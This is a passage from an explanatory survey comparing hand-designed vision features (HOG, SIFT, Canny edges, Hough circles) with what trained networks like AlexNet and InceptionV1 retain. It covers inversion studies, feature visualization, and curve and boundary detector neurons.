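| Fifth convolutional | 9,216 | Fine detail lost, but colours and object positions still clear |
| First and second fully connected | 4,096 each | Rough colours and positions, with the exact arrangement of parts lost |
| Last fully connected | 1,000 | A blurred version of the scene |

The sharpest loss of image information comes between the fifth convolutional layer and the first fully connected one, where Dosovitskiy and Brox's reconstruction error roughly doubles. The fully connected layers lack the grid of positions that the convolutional layers keep.

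The two inversion methods seem to give conflicting results for the last layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstruction of a flamingo contains several copies of the bird or its parts, at different positions and sizes. Dosovitskiy and Brox's reconstructions are blurrier but show large objects in roughly the right place, with the right colours.

Both results can be true because the methods differ. Mahendran and Vedaldi's search can return any smooth image with matching features, even one that no camera would produce, whereas Dosovitskiy and Brox average over real photographs. If flamingos with the same last-layer features appeared equally often on the left and right, the average would show two faint birds. A single bird in the correct place means that, among ordinary photographs, the features indicate its position.

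If an object's colour can be reconstructed from a layer, the layer may contain that colour, but the reconstructing network could also fill in the usual colour for that category of object. To test this, Dosovitskiy and Brox edited an image of a red apple to make a green version and a blue one. They could reconstruct each colour from AlexNet's last layer, so the layer contained information about the colour of that particular apple.

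Most of this information was spread across the small scores the network gave to unlikely categories, which don't count toward the contest's top-5 error. Setting the five largest of the 1,000 outputs to zero hardly changed the reconstruction, but keeping only those five made it much worse.

Dosovitskiy and Brox replaced all the non-zero outputs of the first fully connected layer with a single constant and got almost the same reconstruction. Nearly all the recoverable information was therefore in which neurons were active rather than in their exact values.

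### Discarded by design or by training

HOG is an early stage of the designed pipeline, so its closest counterpart in AlexNet is one of the convolutional layers, which also describe small areas on a grid. Comparing HOG with AlexNet's last layer would bias the comparison against the network. The encoding stage that often follows SIFT discards much more. Counting visual words, for example, discards where each word occurred. According to Vondrick and colleagues, Kato and Harada had to treat reconstructing an image from such counts as a jigsaw puzzle.

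The formulas for HOG and SIFT determine what information is lost. Their designers chose in advance what to discard from every photograph, whether or not it would have helped recognize a particular category.

Training can produce finer distinctions in what a network keeps. Changing the apple's colour changed AlexNet's classification, which may explain why colour survives to the last layer. Mahendran and Vedaldi also inverted the two groups of channels that AlexNet's early layers process separately. One group kept mainly coarse colour and the other kept fine differences in brightness, although nobody had designed the network to divide them this way.

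AlexNet's layers can hold far more image detail than they keep after classification training. Dosovitskiy and Brox retrained the layers together with the inverting network, using only reconstruction error, and could then recover photographs almost perfectly from the fifth convolutional layer. The ordinary network has the same architecture, so its training objective must cause most of the loss of detail at that layer.

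The architecture still loses some information. Even after this retraining, reconstructions from the first layer had a fairly high error, because its filters move four pixels at a time and pooling then discards more positions. The error fell considerably when Dosovitskiy and Brox removed the four-pixel step, which is a human design choice, like the size of HOG's cells.

VGG-16 samples the image more densely than VGG-M, a shallower network, and preserves finer details in its deep convolutional layers. In Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions of a fox, the eyes and nose were clearer with VGG-16 than with VGG-M. For an abstract painting, VGG-16's deep layers kept the general texture but not the positions and colours of individual patches.

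### Different images with the same features

An accurate reconstruction doesn't prove that only one image has those features. In *Exploring the representation capabilities of the HOG descriptor*, Tatu, Lauze and colleagues (2011) altered one image until it had the HOG features of another but still looked like the original. This worked when the HOG patches barely overlapped, and became harder as the overlap increased.

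SIFT descriptors keep more information about an image when their patches overlap. Each descriptor uses 128 numbers to describe a 16 by 16 patch, which has 256 pixels. Without overlap, there are half as many numbers as pixels, so the image can change in many ways without changing the descriptors. Computing a descriptor every 8 pixels in each direction gives twice as many numbers as pixels, which allows far fewer such changes.

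Mahendran and Vedaldi describe the finding more broadly, as showing that any two images can look nearly identical in SIFT space. They argue that the finding doesn't contradict successful inversions, because the alterations require fine, structured noise that hardly ever occurs in photographs. The penalties in their method exclude such noise. When they weakened the penalties for AlexNet's deepest layers, they got images that matched the features well but hardly resembled photographs.

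SIFT and HOG features therefore retain a lot of information about an image if we already know it is a natural photograph. Without that knowledge, far more images could have produced the same features. Networks also have the opposite weakness. Szegedy and colleagues found that a change too small for people to see can alter the category a network predicts.

Inversion also doesn't show which information a classifier uses. A colour may be recoverable from the last layer without affecting the decision. To test whether information affects the decision, researchers have to change or remove it and measure the classifier's response, as Dosovitskiy and Brox did with the apple.

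### Current image encoders

Most current image encoders are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and repeatedly combine information across them. They typically keep a separate feature vector for each patch through the last layer, so they have no direct equivalent of AlexNet's sudden loss of position in its fully connected layers.

Detail is still lost gradually. *Generation as Reverse Encoding* (2026) reports that reconstruction quality falls from 30.2 decibels at an encoder's first layer to 28.3 at the third and 25.5 at the fifth. The typical pixel errors are about 8, 10 and 14 on the 0 to 255 scale. For the final layer of another encoder, DINOv2-B, quality is 18.1 decibels, or an error of about 32, even with a 415-million-parameter decoder, and one reconstruction changes the colour of a hat.

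The same paper also measures how much information survives in the deep features, without reconstructing any images. In DINOv3-L, a 24-layer encoder, it predicts the features at layer 7 from a weighted sum of those at layer 23. The prediction explains 57.4% of the variation in the layer 7 features, whereas the image's category alone explains 4.2%. The deep features therefore contain much more information about the image than its category, and this result doesn't depend on an assumption about what photographs look like.

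In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) tested how closely features must match the original ones for an image to be recovered from them. They added enough noise to the features of 64 photographs to lower their correlation with the original features to 0.3. From the lower and middle layers of the convolutional network VGG19, they could still recover images whose correlation with the original photographs was above 0.9. Results for DINOv2 were similar, but in CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, only the lower layers were this robust. The features seem to record the same information many times over, which lets much of the noise cancel out.

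The training objective also affects how much image detail the final features keep. Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, trained networks to reconstruct images from the last-layer features of SigLIP and SigLIP2. Both encoders have the same architecture and learn to match images with text, but SigLIP2 also learns other tasks, including predicting hidden parts of an image. The reconstructions from SigLIP2's features were better at all four image sizes tested.

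The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because SigLIP2 was trained on text in more languages. Allakhverdov and colleagues also scored reconstructions by their similarity to the originals in the features of CLIP and another SigLIP2 model. These scores could miss details that those encoders discard. But for a 224-pixel image, both encoders have 150,528 numbers in their last layer, exactly as many as the image, so lack of space can't explain the difference.

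## From edges to object boundaries

A sharp change in brightness doesn't always mark the outline of an object. A striped shirt has strong edges at every stripe, while a grey cat on a grey sofa may have hardly any edge around it. *Learning to Detect Natural Image Boundaries* (Martin, Fowlkes and Malik, 2004) defines an edge as an abrupt change in a feature such as brightness or colour, and a boundary as a contour where one object or surface gives way to another. Designers built detectors for edges and boundaries, and the first five layers of InceptionV1 contain neurons that respond to each.

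### Canny's edge detector

In *A Computational Approach to Edge Detection*, Canny (1986) required an edge detector to find real edges without marking false ones, mark each edge close to its true position, and mark it only once. He turned these requirements into formulas and searched for the filter that best met them on a step in brightness with random noise added.

If a detector may mark the same edge more than once, the best filter subtracts the average brightness on one side from the average on the other. On a noisy step, this filter's output is a broad peak covered in small spikes, so a detector that marks peaks would mark the edge several times. Requiring a single mark leads to a smoother filter, close to the first derivative of a Gaussian. The Gaussian derivative scores about 20% worse than this filter on detection and position combined, but Canny used it because it takes much less computation.

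The filter's width involves a trade-off. Making it four times as wide doubles the strength of the response relative to the noise but halves the accuracy of the edge's position.

A lecture slide by Girod (2013), in *Canny Edge Detector*, breaks the method into five steps:

1. Smooth the image with a Gaussian filter.
2. Calculate the strength and direction of the gradient at each pixel.
3. Thin the edges by keeping only pixels where the gradient is strongest across the edge.
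4. Use two thresholds to sort the remaining pixels into strong and weak.
5. Discard weak pixels that don't connect to strong ones.

SIFT and HOG also calculate gradients but add them up in histograms, whereas Canny's detector produces a map of thin lines. Smoothing spreads an edge over several pixels, so the gradient strengths across it might be 5, 20, 40, 25, 5. Thinning keeps the 40 and sets the rest to zero.

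The two thresholds prevent gaps. Suppose the strengths along a contour are 45, 32, 24, 33, 42. A single threshold of 35 keeps only the two ends. Lowering it to 20 restores the contour but also admits specks of noise with a strength of 25. With thresholds of 40 and 20, the ends count as strong, and the detector keeps the weaker pixels between them because they connect to the ends. It discards an isolated speck of 25 because the speck connects to no strong pixel. Canny called this thresholding with hysteresis and set the high threshold at two or three times the low one.

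### Learning to weigh designed cues

Canny's detector marks many edges inside textured areas and can miss the boundary between two textures of similar average brightness. Martin and colleagues addressed both problems by comparing regions instead of neighbouring pixels.

At each pixel, their detector draws a small disc, cuts it in half along a diameter and makes a histogram of the contents of each half. It repeats this at eight orientations. The difference between the two histograms is

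χ²(g, h) = ½ Σ (g_i − h_i)² / (g_i + h_i)

where g_i and h_i are the shares of the two halves that fall in bin i. The result is 0 for identical histograms and 1 for histograms with no overlap.

Suppose a piece of cloth with narrow stripes of brightness 10 and 50 lies next to a plain piece of brightness 30, so that both have an average brightness of 30. When the disc lies entirely on the stripes, each half contains about as much 10 as 50, so the difference is close to 0 even though every stripe has sharp edges. When the diameter lies along the join, one half is split between 10 and 50 and the other is all 30. The difference is then ½(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1, the largest possible. The real detector smooths its brightness histograms, which would lower this value a little. The method works less well when the stripes are wide compared with the disc.

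Martin and colleagues computed this difference for brightness, colour and texture. For texture, they applied 13 small filters to the image, 12 oriented and one that compares a spot with its surroundings. A clustering algorithm sorted the filter responses into groups called textons, which correspond to simple patterns such as steps, bars and corners. The detector labelled each pixel with its nearest texton, then compared the texton histograms of the two half-discs.

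The final step combines the three cues into the probability that a boundary passes through the pixel:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = 0.31B + 0.53C + 0.44T − 3.08

B, C and T are the brightness, colour and texture differences, each divided by its standard deviation. If all three are zero, the probability of a boundary is 4%. If C is 4 and the others are zero, it rises to 28%, and if all three are 4, it reaches 88%. Several moderate cues together can therefore indicate a boundary that none of them would establish alone.

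People designed the cues, but the four numbers in the formula came from training. Martin and colleagues fitted the formula to the outlines in 200 photographs that volunteers had divided into "things" or "parts of things". They also tried more complicated classifiers, hoping to find interactions between the cues, such as giving less weight to brightness edges inside a texture. None did much better than the weighted sum.

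On 100 other photographs, the detector clearly outperformed Canny's, mainly because of how it handled texture, but it still did worse than people. In one photograph, volunteers agreed on the top edge of a man's shoulder although nothing in the pixels marked it, so they must have used their knowledge of bodies. Martin and colleagues cite preliminary work suggesting that people who see only small patches do about as well as the detector.

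### How feature visualization works

No formula identifies which neurons in a trained network detect boundaries, but feature visualization is one way to find them. Like Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversion, it starts with random noise and uses backpropagation to adjust the pixels step by step. The adjustments increase one chosen neuron's output, rather than match the features of a photograph, until the image shows a pattern to which that neuron responds strongly.

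For the edge detector (−1, 0, 1), with pixel values limited to the range 0 to 100, the search arrives at 0 on the left and 100 on the right. The middle pixel keeps its random starting value because its weight is zero. The image correctly shows a dark-to-light edge but doesn't show how the filter responds to weaker edges. As with inversion, a single search can also miss other patterns that would activate the filter equally strongly, so researchers sometimes generate several images at once and reward differences between them.

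*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) argues that feature visualization provides causal evidence, because the search changes pixels only to make the neuron respond more. The paper also uses dataset examples, photographs that produce strong responses, which show how the neuron behaves on ordinary images and can reveal a second kind of stimulus that the search missed. On their own, these photographs leave the cause uncertain, because each contains many things at once.

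Later experiments raised doubts about the visualizations. In 2021, Borowski and colleagues showed people either feature visualizations or dataset examples for an InceptionV1 neuron and asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. People chose correctly 82% of the time with the visualizations and 92% with the dataset examples, where guessing would give 50%. In 2023, Geirhos and colleagues altered networks so that their visualizations showed arbitrary images, without changing the networks' behaviour on photographs. They also found that unaltered networks process visualizations very differently from photographs. A visualization is therefore a useful hint about a neuron, but other tests have to confirm it.

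Dataset examples can also mislead if researchers look only at the strongest responses. To guard against this, Gorton (2024) sampled photographs from ten levels of response, from near zero to the maximum, in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*.

### Lines and textures in InceptionV1

"An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1" sorts the 1,056 neurons in the network's first five layers into families. The paper describes these families as ad hoc, so the number of neurons in each depends partly on how people chose to group them.

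Line detectors appear in the third layer, conv2d2, after the Gabor and colour-contrast filters of the first layer and the complex Gabor neurons of the second. They make up about a quarter of the third layer's neurons and respond more strongly to one long line than to the repeated stripes of a Gabor pattern. The layer's 3 by 3 filters can build them by placing short edge segments end to end. A small curve that runs along part of the line also produces a moderate response.

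The next layer, mixed3a, contains fifteen high-low frequency detectors. Each responds to fine, rapidly varying detail on one side and a smooth or blurred area on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes them as an unexpected feature. Their dataset examples include a hummingbird's head feathers and a microphone's metal lattice against blurred backgrounds. Photographs often show the object in focus and the background out of focus, so this change in detail is a good clue to a boundary. The neurons also respond to watermark text and to other changes in texture where no object ends.

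Besides visualizing the neurons in this family, the researchers tested them on generated images with a different frequency on each side, varying the ratio of the frequencies and rotating the images. Each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the neurons covered all 360 degrees.

They also examined the weights from conv2d2. The strongest connections to all the detectors came from the same two groups of neurons. When the researchers showed the network patterns of a single frequency, one group responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, mostly regardless of orientation. Each detector places these two groups on opposite sides, with positive weights for the frequency it looks for on that side and negative weights for the other. In simplified form, a detector for fine detail on the left computes

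max(0, H_left − H_right + L_right − L_left)

where H and L are the responses of the high-frequency and low-frequency groups. If sharp feathers on the left give H = 8 and L = 2, and a blurred background on the right gives H = 1 and L = 6, the output is 11. If feathers cover both sides, it is 0. The mirror image of the first case gives −11 before ReLU and 0 after it, so the network needs a second detector for that direction.

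The researchers found similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, all about 30% of the way through the layers. The detectors they analyzed in other networks had the same two components as those in InceptionV1. A version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places, instead of ImageNet's objects, also had some likely candidates for the same kind of neuron.

### Did designers already have this cue?

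The texture cue of Martin and colleagues could already do much the same thing. Sharp feathers and a blurred background produce different filter responses, so the two halves of a disc placed across the boundary have different texton histograms. Both methods measure texture separately on each side of a line and respond when the measurements differ.

The designed cue is more general. It should detect a boundary between vertical and horizontal stripes of the same width, whereas a high-low frequency detector should hardly respond, because its inputs depend little on orientation. The designed cue also gives the same value whichever side has the finer texture, since swapping g and h leaves χ² unchanged. The network learns separate detectors for the two directions, and its responses stop depending on direction only in the next layer.

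The researchers' surprise therefore seems to reflect expectations about networks more than a gap in computer vision. Designers had long known that a change of texture can reveal a boundary. Less obvious was that a network trained only to name objects would devote a family of neurons to changes in fineness. (The researchers did notice a smaller resemblance to a designed filter. Some of the weights follow the pattern 1, 2, 1, as in the Sobel filter, which averages along an edge while taking the difference across it.)

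### Boundary detectors

Neurons that combine several cues appear in the fifth layer, mixed3b. One of them, neuron 345, detects vertical boundaries. It has positive weights, arranged along a vertical line, from neurons that detect edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines, and from high-low frequency detectors. The high-low frequency detectors for both directions have similar weights, so the neuron responds whether the finer texture is on the left or the right. The complex Gabor neurons similarly respond regardless of the direction of contrast.

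The network seems to use its high-low frequency detectors mainly to detect boundaries. Of the 20 mixed3b neurons most strongly connected to them, eight help detect boundaries. A neuron with negative weights for a boundary at some position responds best when the surface continues there, so it can detect where an object continues as well as where it ends.

Neuron 376, another boundary detector, responds more strongly when there is fur on one side. Gorton studied such mixtures with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that applies the idea of sparse coding to the activity of a layer's neurons instead of patches of photographs. Each pattern it learns is a combination of neurons that are active together. The autoencoder appeared to split neuron 376 into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur, both with the same orientation. Combinations of neurons may therefore separate boundary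 detection from other features better than individual neurons do. Gorton presents this as one of several examples and does not systematically test how often such splits occur.

### Which steps have counterparts

The InceptionV1 researchers do not seem to have compared these neurons with either hand-engineered detector. The matches in the table are inferences from the published descriptions.

| Step | Designed version | Closest match in InceptionV1 |
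|---|---|---|
| Measure changes in brightness | Gradient or half-disc difference | Gabor neurons |
| Measure changes in colour and texture | Half-disc differences | Colour-contrast and high-low frequency detectors |
| Ignore which side is which | Gradient strength or χ² | Positive weights for both directions |
| Combine cues | Weighted sum and logistic function | Weighted sum and ReLU in mixed3b |
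| Thin the response | Keep the strongest pixel across the edge | None reported |
| Link weak points to strong ones | Two thresholds | None reported; line detectors do part of the job |

The two systems are most alike in how they combine cues. Both add up evidence from brightness, colour and texture with learned weights, and Martin and colleagues' experiments suggest that a weighted sum works nearly as well as anything more elaborate. But their formula combines cues measured at a single point, while a neuron in mixed3b has weights at many positions and so also specifies the boundary's shape. Their formula was also fitted to outlines that people drew, whereas InceptionV1 learned only from object labels. Its boundary detectors must therefore have formed because they helped later layers recognise those objects.

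The evidence for the match is mostly weights, visualizations and examples. A stronger test would score the mixed3b neurons against outlines drawn by people, as Martin and colleagues did with their detector.

An ordinary layer could thin edges approximately. Applying the filter (−1, 2, −1) and then ReLU to the edge strengths 0, 5, 20, 40, 25, 5, 0 gives 0, 0, 35, 5, 0, with most of the response at the peak. No one appears to have reported a family of neurons that does this. Lines one pixel wide are useful in a contour map, but a classifier may have little use for them, since its pooling layers soon discard such exact positions.

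Linking is harder for a convolutional layer to reproduce. Canny's rule can follow a contour of any length, since each weak pixel can connect to a strong one through a chain of others, whereas a neuron receives input only from a fixed window. A line detector can still bridge a small gap, because strong segments on either side raise the sum, but segments outside the window have no effect. This limit may not matter much, since linking improved results only marginally when Martin and colleagues tested Canny's detector with and without the two thresholds.

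### Edge detectors built into a network

Researchers can also give a network an edge detector and test whether it helps. Le and Kayal (2020) did this in *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* because they doubted that ordinary neurons detect edges independently of colour.

A single first-layer neuron can't respond more strongly to both a dark-to-light edge and its reverse than to a flat grey patch, because it computes a weighted sum before ReLU. The sums for the two edges average to the sum for the flat patch, so at least one edge scores no higher than the patch. Le and Kayal trained one neuron to distinguish coloured diagonal edges from random noise, and its accuracy stayed at about 50%. Adding a hidden layer of three filters raised the accuracy to 99.9%.

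Le and Kayal then tested how well individual neurons in a trained VGG-16 could distinguish edges of random colours from noise. Even with the best threshold for each neuron, the best neurons reached only about 56% accuracy in the first layer and 60% to 63% in the second. In the third layer, the best neurons reached 87% to 98%, depending on the edge's angle. (The network was trained on ImageNet according to the paper's text, but on CIFAR-10 according to a caption.)

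Le and Kayal's replacement for a first-layer neuron computes

o = Σ_c α_c |w · (p_c − p̄_c)| + b

where p_c is the patch in colour channel c, p̄_c is its average, w is one learned filter shared by all three channels, and each α_c is a positive weight. If red rises from 10 to 50 across an edge while green falls from 50 to 10, an ordinary neuron that applies (−1, 0, 1) equally to both channels gets 40 − 40 = 0. The edge unit gets 40 + 40 = 80 when both channel weights are 1.

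They replaced the first layer of two networks with these units and tested the networks on normal images, negatives and images with shifted colours. In half the tests, the training images also included colour shifts. The numbers are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Network and training images | First layer | Normal | Negatives | Shifted colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 82.8 | 32.7 | 61.4 |
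| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Edge units | 77.5 | 76.3 | 73.2 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 with colour shifts | Ordinary | 82.3 | 51.3 | 80.5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 with colour shifts | Edge units | 81.1 | 81.1 | 80.4 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | Ordinary | 52.4 | 11.6 | 31.0 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | Edge units | 44.1 | 42.5 | 33.6 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet with colour shifts | Ordinary | 48.6 | 19.7 | 46.7 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet with colour shifts | Edge units | 42.3 | 41.6 | 41.2 |

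The edge units made the networks far more accurate on negatives, but this follows almost directly from the formula. A negative reverses the sign of every difference in brightness, and the absolute value removes that sign. Shifted colours are a more demanding test, and the advantage disappeared once training included similar images. With that training, the ordinary network was 5.5 points more accurate on shifted colours on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-pixel images in 200 categories.

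On normal images, the edge units always lowered accuracy, by between 1.2 and 8.3 points. They discard absolute colour and the direction of contrast in the first layer, so no later layer can use either. In InceptionV1, some neurons keep both and others ignore them, so later layers can use whichever version helps. Some of the loss may also arise because, as Le and Kayal point out, designers had spent years tuning the rest of these networks to work with an ordinary first layer.

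## What curve neurons respond to

Straight-line detectors match only short pieces of curved outlines, such as a wheel's rim or the top of a dog's head. Designers therefore built separate methods for finding curves. InceptionV1 also has ten neurons in its fifth layer, mixed3b, that respond to curves.

### How designed methods find curves

The Hough transform finds simple shapes by voting. Duda and Hart (1972), in *Use of the Hough Transformation To Detect Lines and Curves in Pictures*, described a circle by its centre (a, b) and radius c, so every point (x, y) on it satisfies

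(x − a)² + (y − b)² = c²

An edge detector first marks the points where brightness changes. Each edge point then votes for every circle that could pass through it, and these circles form a cone in the three-dimensional space of a, b and c. A circle that is actually in the picture gets a vote from every edge point on its outline, so the cones for those points cross at that circle's values of a, b and c.

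Suppose the edge points are (5, 0), (0, 5), (−5, 0) and (3, 4). All four are 5 units from the origin, so the circle with centre (0, 0) and radius 5 gets four votes. The point (5, 0) also votes for the circle of radius 5 around (2, 4), but the other three points don't. The program keeps the votes in a grid of counters and reports the cells with high counts. With 100 possible values for each of the centre's two coordinates and the radius, it needs a million counters. Straight lines need only 10,000, because two numbers are enough to describe a line.

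The votes don't depend on whether the points are next to each other, so unrelated points can produce a false detection. Duda and Hart only sketched the version for circles. *Finding circles by an array of accumulators* extends it to arcs and to shapes that are only roughly circular.

Tracing methods instead follow a curve from point to point, whatever its shape. Steger (1996), in *An Unbiased Detector of Curvilinear Structures*, traced thin lines such as roads in aerial photographs. His program marks the points where brightness peaks sharply across the line and starts from the strongest one. It then looks at the three neighbours that lie ahead and adds the one with the smallest value of

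d + β

where d is the distance in pixels and β is the change of direction in radians. A neighbour 1.3 pixels away with a turn of 0.1 scores 1.4, so it beats a neighbour 1 pixel away with a turn of 0.5. Two thresholds decide where a line may start and how far it continues, much as in Canny's edge detector. The output is a linked line, with a position finer than one pixel and a width at each point.

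The Hough transform gives a centre and a radius, and Steger's program gives a path. A curve neuron gives a single number at each position, and researchers have to use experiments to work out what that number measures.

### Four claims about ten neurons

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, ran those experiments on the ten mixed3b neurons. They think people disagree about whether neurons detect recognisable things partly because "detect" can mean several things, so they separate four claims:

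- Causality: the neuron responds to the curve itself, and not to something that often appears alongside curves.
- Generality: it responds to curves of many radii, whatever their colour, brightness or texture.
- Purity: it has no meaningful second function.
- Family: together, the neurons cover all orientations.

A neuron that really detected clocks would often respond to curved outlines but would fail the causality test. A neuron that detected both curves and car doors could pass that test but fail the purity test.

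Feature visualization produced images of curves every time, even when the search rewarded images for differing from one another. This supports causality, subject to the reservations about visualizations in the previous section. It supports purity only for strong responses, because the visualizations would not show a second kind of stimulus that always produced weak responses.

### Responses to photographs

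Because the work with photographs took a lot of manual labour, the researchers did most of it on one neuron, 3b:379. The neuron's average output before ReLU is about −200, and it fires (has a positive output) in about 11% of cases. Strong responses are rare, and their frequency falls roughly exponentially as the activation rises.

Cammarata and colleagues sampled images from the whole range of a curve neuron's outputs. The strongest responses came from curves like the one in the neuron's visualization. Weaker responses came from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Outputs near zero came mostly from straight lines or images without arcs, and the most negative outputs came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's preferred orientation. This gradual decline is good evidence for purity, since most of the weaker responses seem to come from imperfect matches.

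Many of the images that activated the neuron most strongly showed clocks, so it might have been detecting clocks. To find out which part of an image mattered, the researchers used attribution, which splits a neuron's output before ReLU into contributions from the neurons in the layer below, here mixed3a. If two of those neurons output 10 and 4, and their weights are 3 and −2, they contribute 30 and −8. The researchers then used feature visualization to turn the contributions into pictures, which showed curves. This suggests that the neuron responds to a clock because of its round edge.

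Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the neuron's activations. He sampled a fixed number from each activation range and used four labels: curve, imperfect curve, unrelated image, and opposing curve (more than 45 degrees from the neuron's preferred orientation). The labels matched the activations well, but the neuron responded to many images that he hadn't labelled as curves or imperfect curves.

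Attribution pictures revealed faint curves in many of these images, and the researchers suggest that the neuron is better than people at finding them. Cammarata had trouble judging faint curves because looking at so many curves had given him afterimages. This is plausible, but the evidence is partly circular. The attribution pictures show what the contributing mixed3a neurons respond to, and some of those neurons are curve detectors themselves. If noise in a photograph excited them, the picture could show a curve that wasn't there. Labels from several people with no stake in the result would be a more independent check.

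### Curves that the neuron may miss

Sampling evenly across activation levels hides how rare strong responses are. After the researchers corrected for this, they found that the neuron responded weakly or not at all to most images labelled as curves.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 100 out of a million image patches activate the neuron strongly, and 95 of them contain curves. Another 890,000 patches don't activate it, and a person labels 8,900 of these (1%) as curves. Strong activation then indicates a curve 95% of the time, yet the neuron misses most of the labelled curves. If all 8,900 labels are mistakes, the neuron may not have missed any curves.

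Cammarata and colleagues attribute the result at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves, so they did not calculate what share of all curves the neuron finds. Their experiment with photographs shows that a strong response is good evidence of a curve. It does not show whether a weak response reliably indicates that no curve is present, which someone choosing a curve detector for practical use would also need to know.

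They also measured how much each kind of image contributes to the neuron's average activation,

E = Σ x p(x)

where x is an activation and p(x) is how often it occurs. An activation of 500 that occurs once in 10,000 cases contributes 0.05, as much as an activation of 5 that occurs once in 100. This is a reasonable measure of the neuron's influence, since the next layer multiplies each activation by a weight.

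Curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of this average. Cammarata and colleagues regard this as consistent with a curve detector that sometimes misfires on noisy images, and with some labeling errors. However, the other 45% comes from images in which a person found no suitable curve, so the figure alone is weak support for purity. The sampled images are stronger support because no second kind of object stood out among the strong responses.

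### Rotated photographs and drawn curves

To test the claim that the neurons form a family, the researchers measured how the neurons' responses to photographs changed with orientation. Each neuron's response followed a bell curve around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron's response fell, another's rose.

Photographs don't come with measurements of the curves in them, so Cammarata and colleagues also drew curves with known orientations and radii. Some drawings produced activations 24 standard deviations above the average for the photographs. This is the most direct evidence that curves cause the activations, because the drawings contain no clocks, wheels or fur. But 24 standard deviations is less extraordinary than it sounds, because the activations have an exponential tail, which makes extreme values far more common than in a bell-shaped distribution. The average also comes from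 image positions that mostly contain no clear curve.

Changing the colour of the drawings or filling in the shapes made little difference to the curve neurons' responses, which suggests that they respond to curves in general. A single first-layer neuron couldn't do this. The evidence about texture comes more from the photographs, where curves appear on many kinds of surface.

The neurons also responded to curves with a wide range of radii. Tight curves activated each neuron over a wider range of orientations than gentle ones, because a tight curve turns through more directions. An arc 40 pixels long turns through 57 degrees on a circle of radius 40, but through 115 degrees on a circle of radius 20. A straight edge partially activated the neurons within a narrow band of orientations.

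Because straight edges could activate the neurons, the researchers used angles made from two straight lines to test whether any shape with roughly the right orientation would too. A neuron responded when either line matched the direction of its preferred curve, and most strongly when both did and the angle looked most like that curve. The researchers then rounded the corner in steps, and each step raised the strongest response, so the neurons respond more to a curve than to an angle in the same place. Angles are only one alternative to curves, though, and the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't draw every possible shape.

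### Why drawings are not enough

Experiments on AlexNet show that drawings can mislead. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, showed the network 362 simple white shapes that earlier researchers had used to study V4, a middle stage of the monkey visual system. They fitted each neuron's responses with a model that has two bell-shaped tuning curves, one for how sharply an outline bends and one for where around the shape the bend occurs.

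The photographs that most activated neuron 113 in the second convolutional layer contained lines of one orientation. Pointed shapes had also activated the neuron because they had long sides in that orientation, so it seemed to detect sharp corners pointing to the upper left. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.78 with the neuron's actual responses. Its tuning width was 23 degrees, meaning that a corner 23 degrees away from the preferred direction should produce 61% of the peak response.

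When Pospisil and colleagues shifted the drawings 13 pixels to the left, the neuron's overall response was still 87% of its maximum, but its responses to the shapes before and after the shift were almost uncorrelated. A neuron that detected corners should have kept responding most to the same shapes.

In the third to fifth convolutional layers, the photographs more often showed parts of object boundaries, matching the drawings. One neuron responded to the lower edges of light objects, often dog paws, and another to pointed tops such as wolf ears and steeples. Training helped produce these responses. In an untrained network, only about 14% of neurons had a correlation with the model above 0.5, and none had a correlation as high as the highest in the trained network.

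Drawings and photographs both suggest that 3b:379 responds to curves, so it probably isn't another case like neuron 113. Only 3b:379 went through the hand-labelling experiment, so the evidence for the other nine mixed3b neurons comes more from visualizations, orientation tests and drawings.

Neuron 406 in mixed4a, the next layer of InceptionV1, responds to upward-facing curves and, less predictably, to curves at two other angles. The photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans from an angle, so Cammarata and colleagues conclude that it is better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions. They admit that deciding when a curve detector has become an object detector is partly subjective.

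### Sharp drops and missing orientations

Some changes to a drawn curve are almost invisible to people but alter a neuron's response by several standard deviations. On a plot of response against orientation and curvature, these changes show up as thin wisps instead of a smooth patch. The neurons respond to a wide range of curves, but not reliably to every curve in that range. Cammarata and colleagues found the same weakness as early as the second layer, among the complex Gabor neurons. They varied only orientation and curvature, and suspect that changing individual pixels would reveal worse failures.

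Designed detectors can also have sudden drops in sensitivity. Duda and Hart tested their line finder on a picture of a box, using orientations spaced 20 degrees apart. It missed one edge on the top of the box because the edge's orientation fell between two of the tested values, 80 and 100 degrees. They had chosen the wide spacing to keep the grid small and recommended finer steps in practice. The curve neurons, by contrast, have no single setting that controls their sensitivity.

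The ten mixed3b neurons also cover orientations unevenly. They leave two large gaps for curves facing roughly one way and smaller gaps on the opposite side, whereas a designer would probably space ten detectors 36 degrees apart. The family claim is therefore only approximately true of them. Other neurons, called double curve detectors, respond to curves in two orientations and help fill the gaps, although their response doesn't show which of the two is present. Gorton later found combinations of neurons that fill several of the gaps.

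In the two layers before mixed3b, many curve neurons also respond weakly to curves rotated 180 degrees from their preferred orientation. Cammarata and colleagues call these responses echoes. The ten mixed3b neurons don't have echoes, so they distinguish opposite sides of a circle better than the earlier neurons do.

### Short lines across the curve

Visualizations of curve neurons contain many short lines at right angles to the curve, on both sides of it. Cammarata and colleagues call this effect combing. The lines seem to activate the neurons slightly, although they are not part of the curve.

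They would add little to the correct circle's count in a Hough transform. Each point on such a line is a different distance from the circle's centre, so at most one can vote for the correct circle, and the rest vote for other circles.

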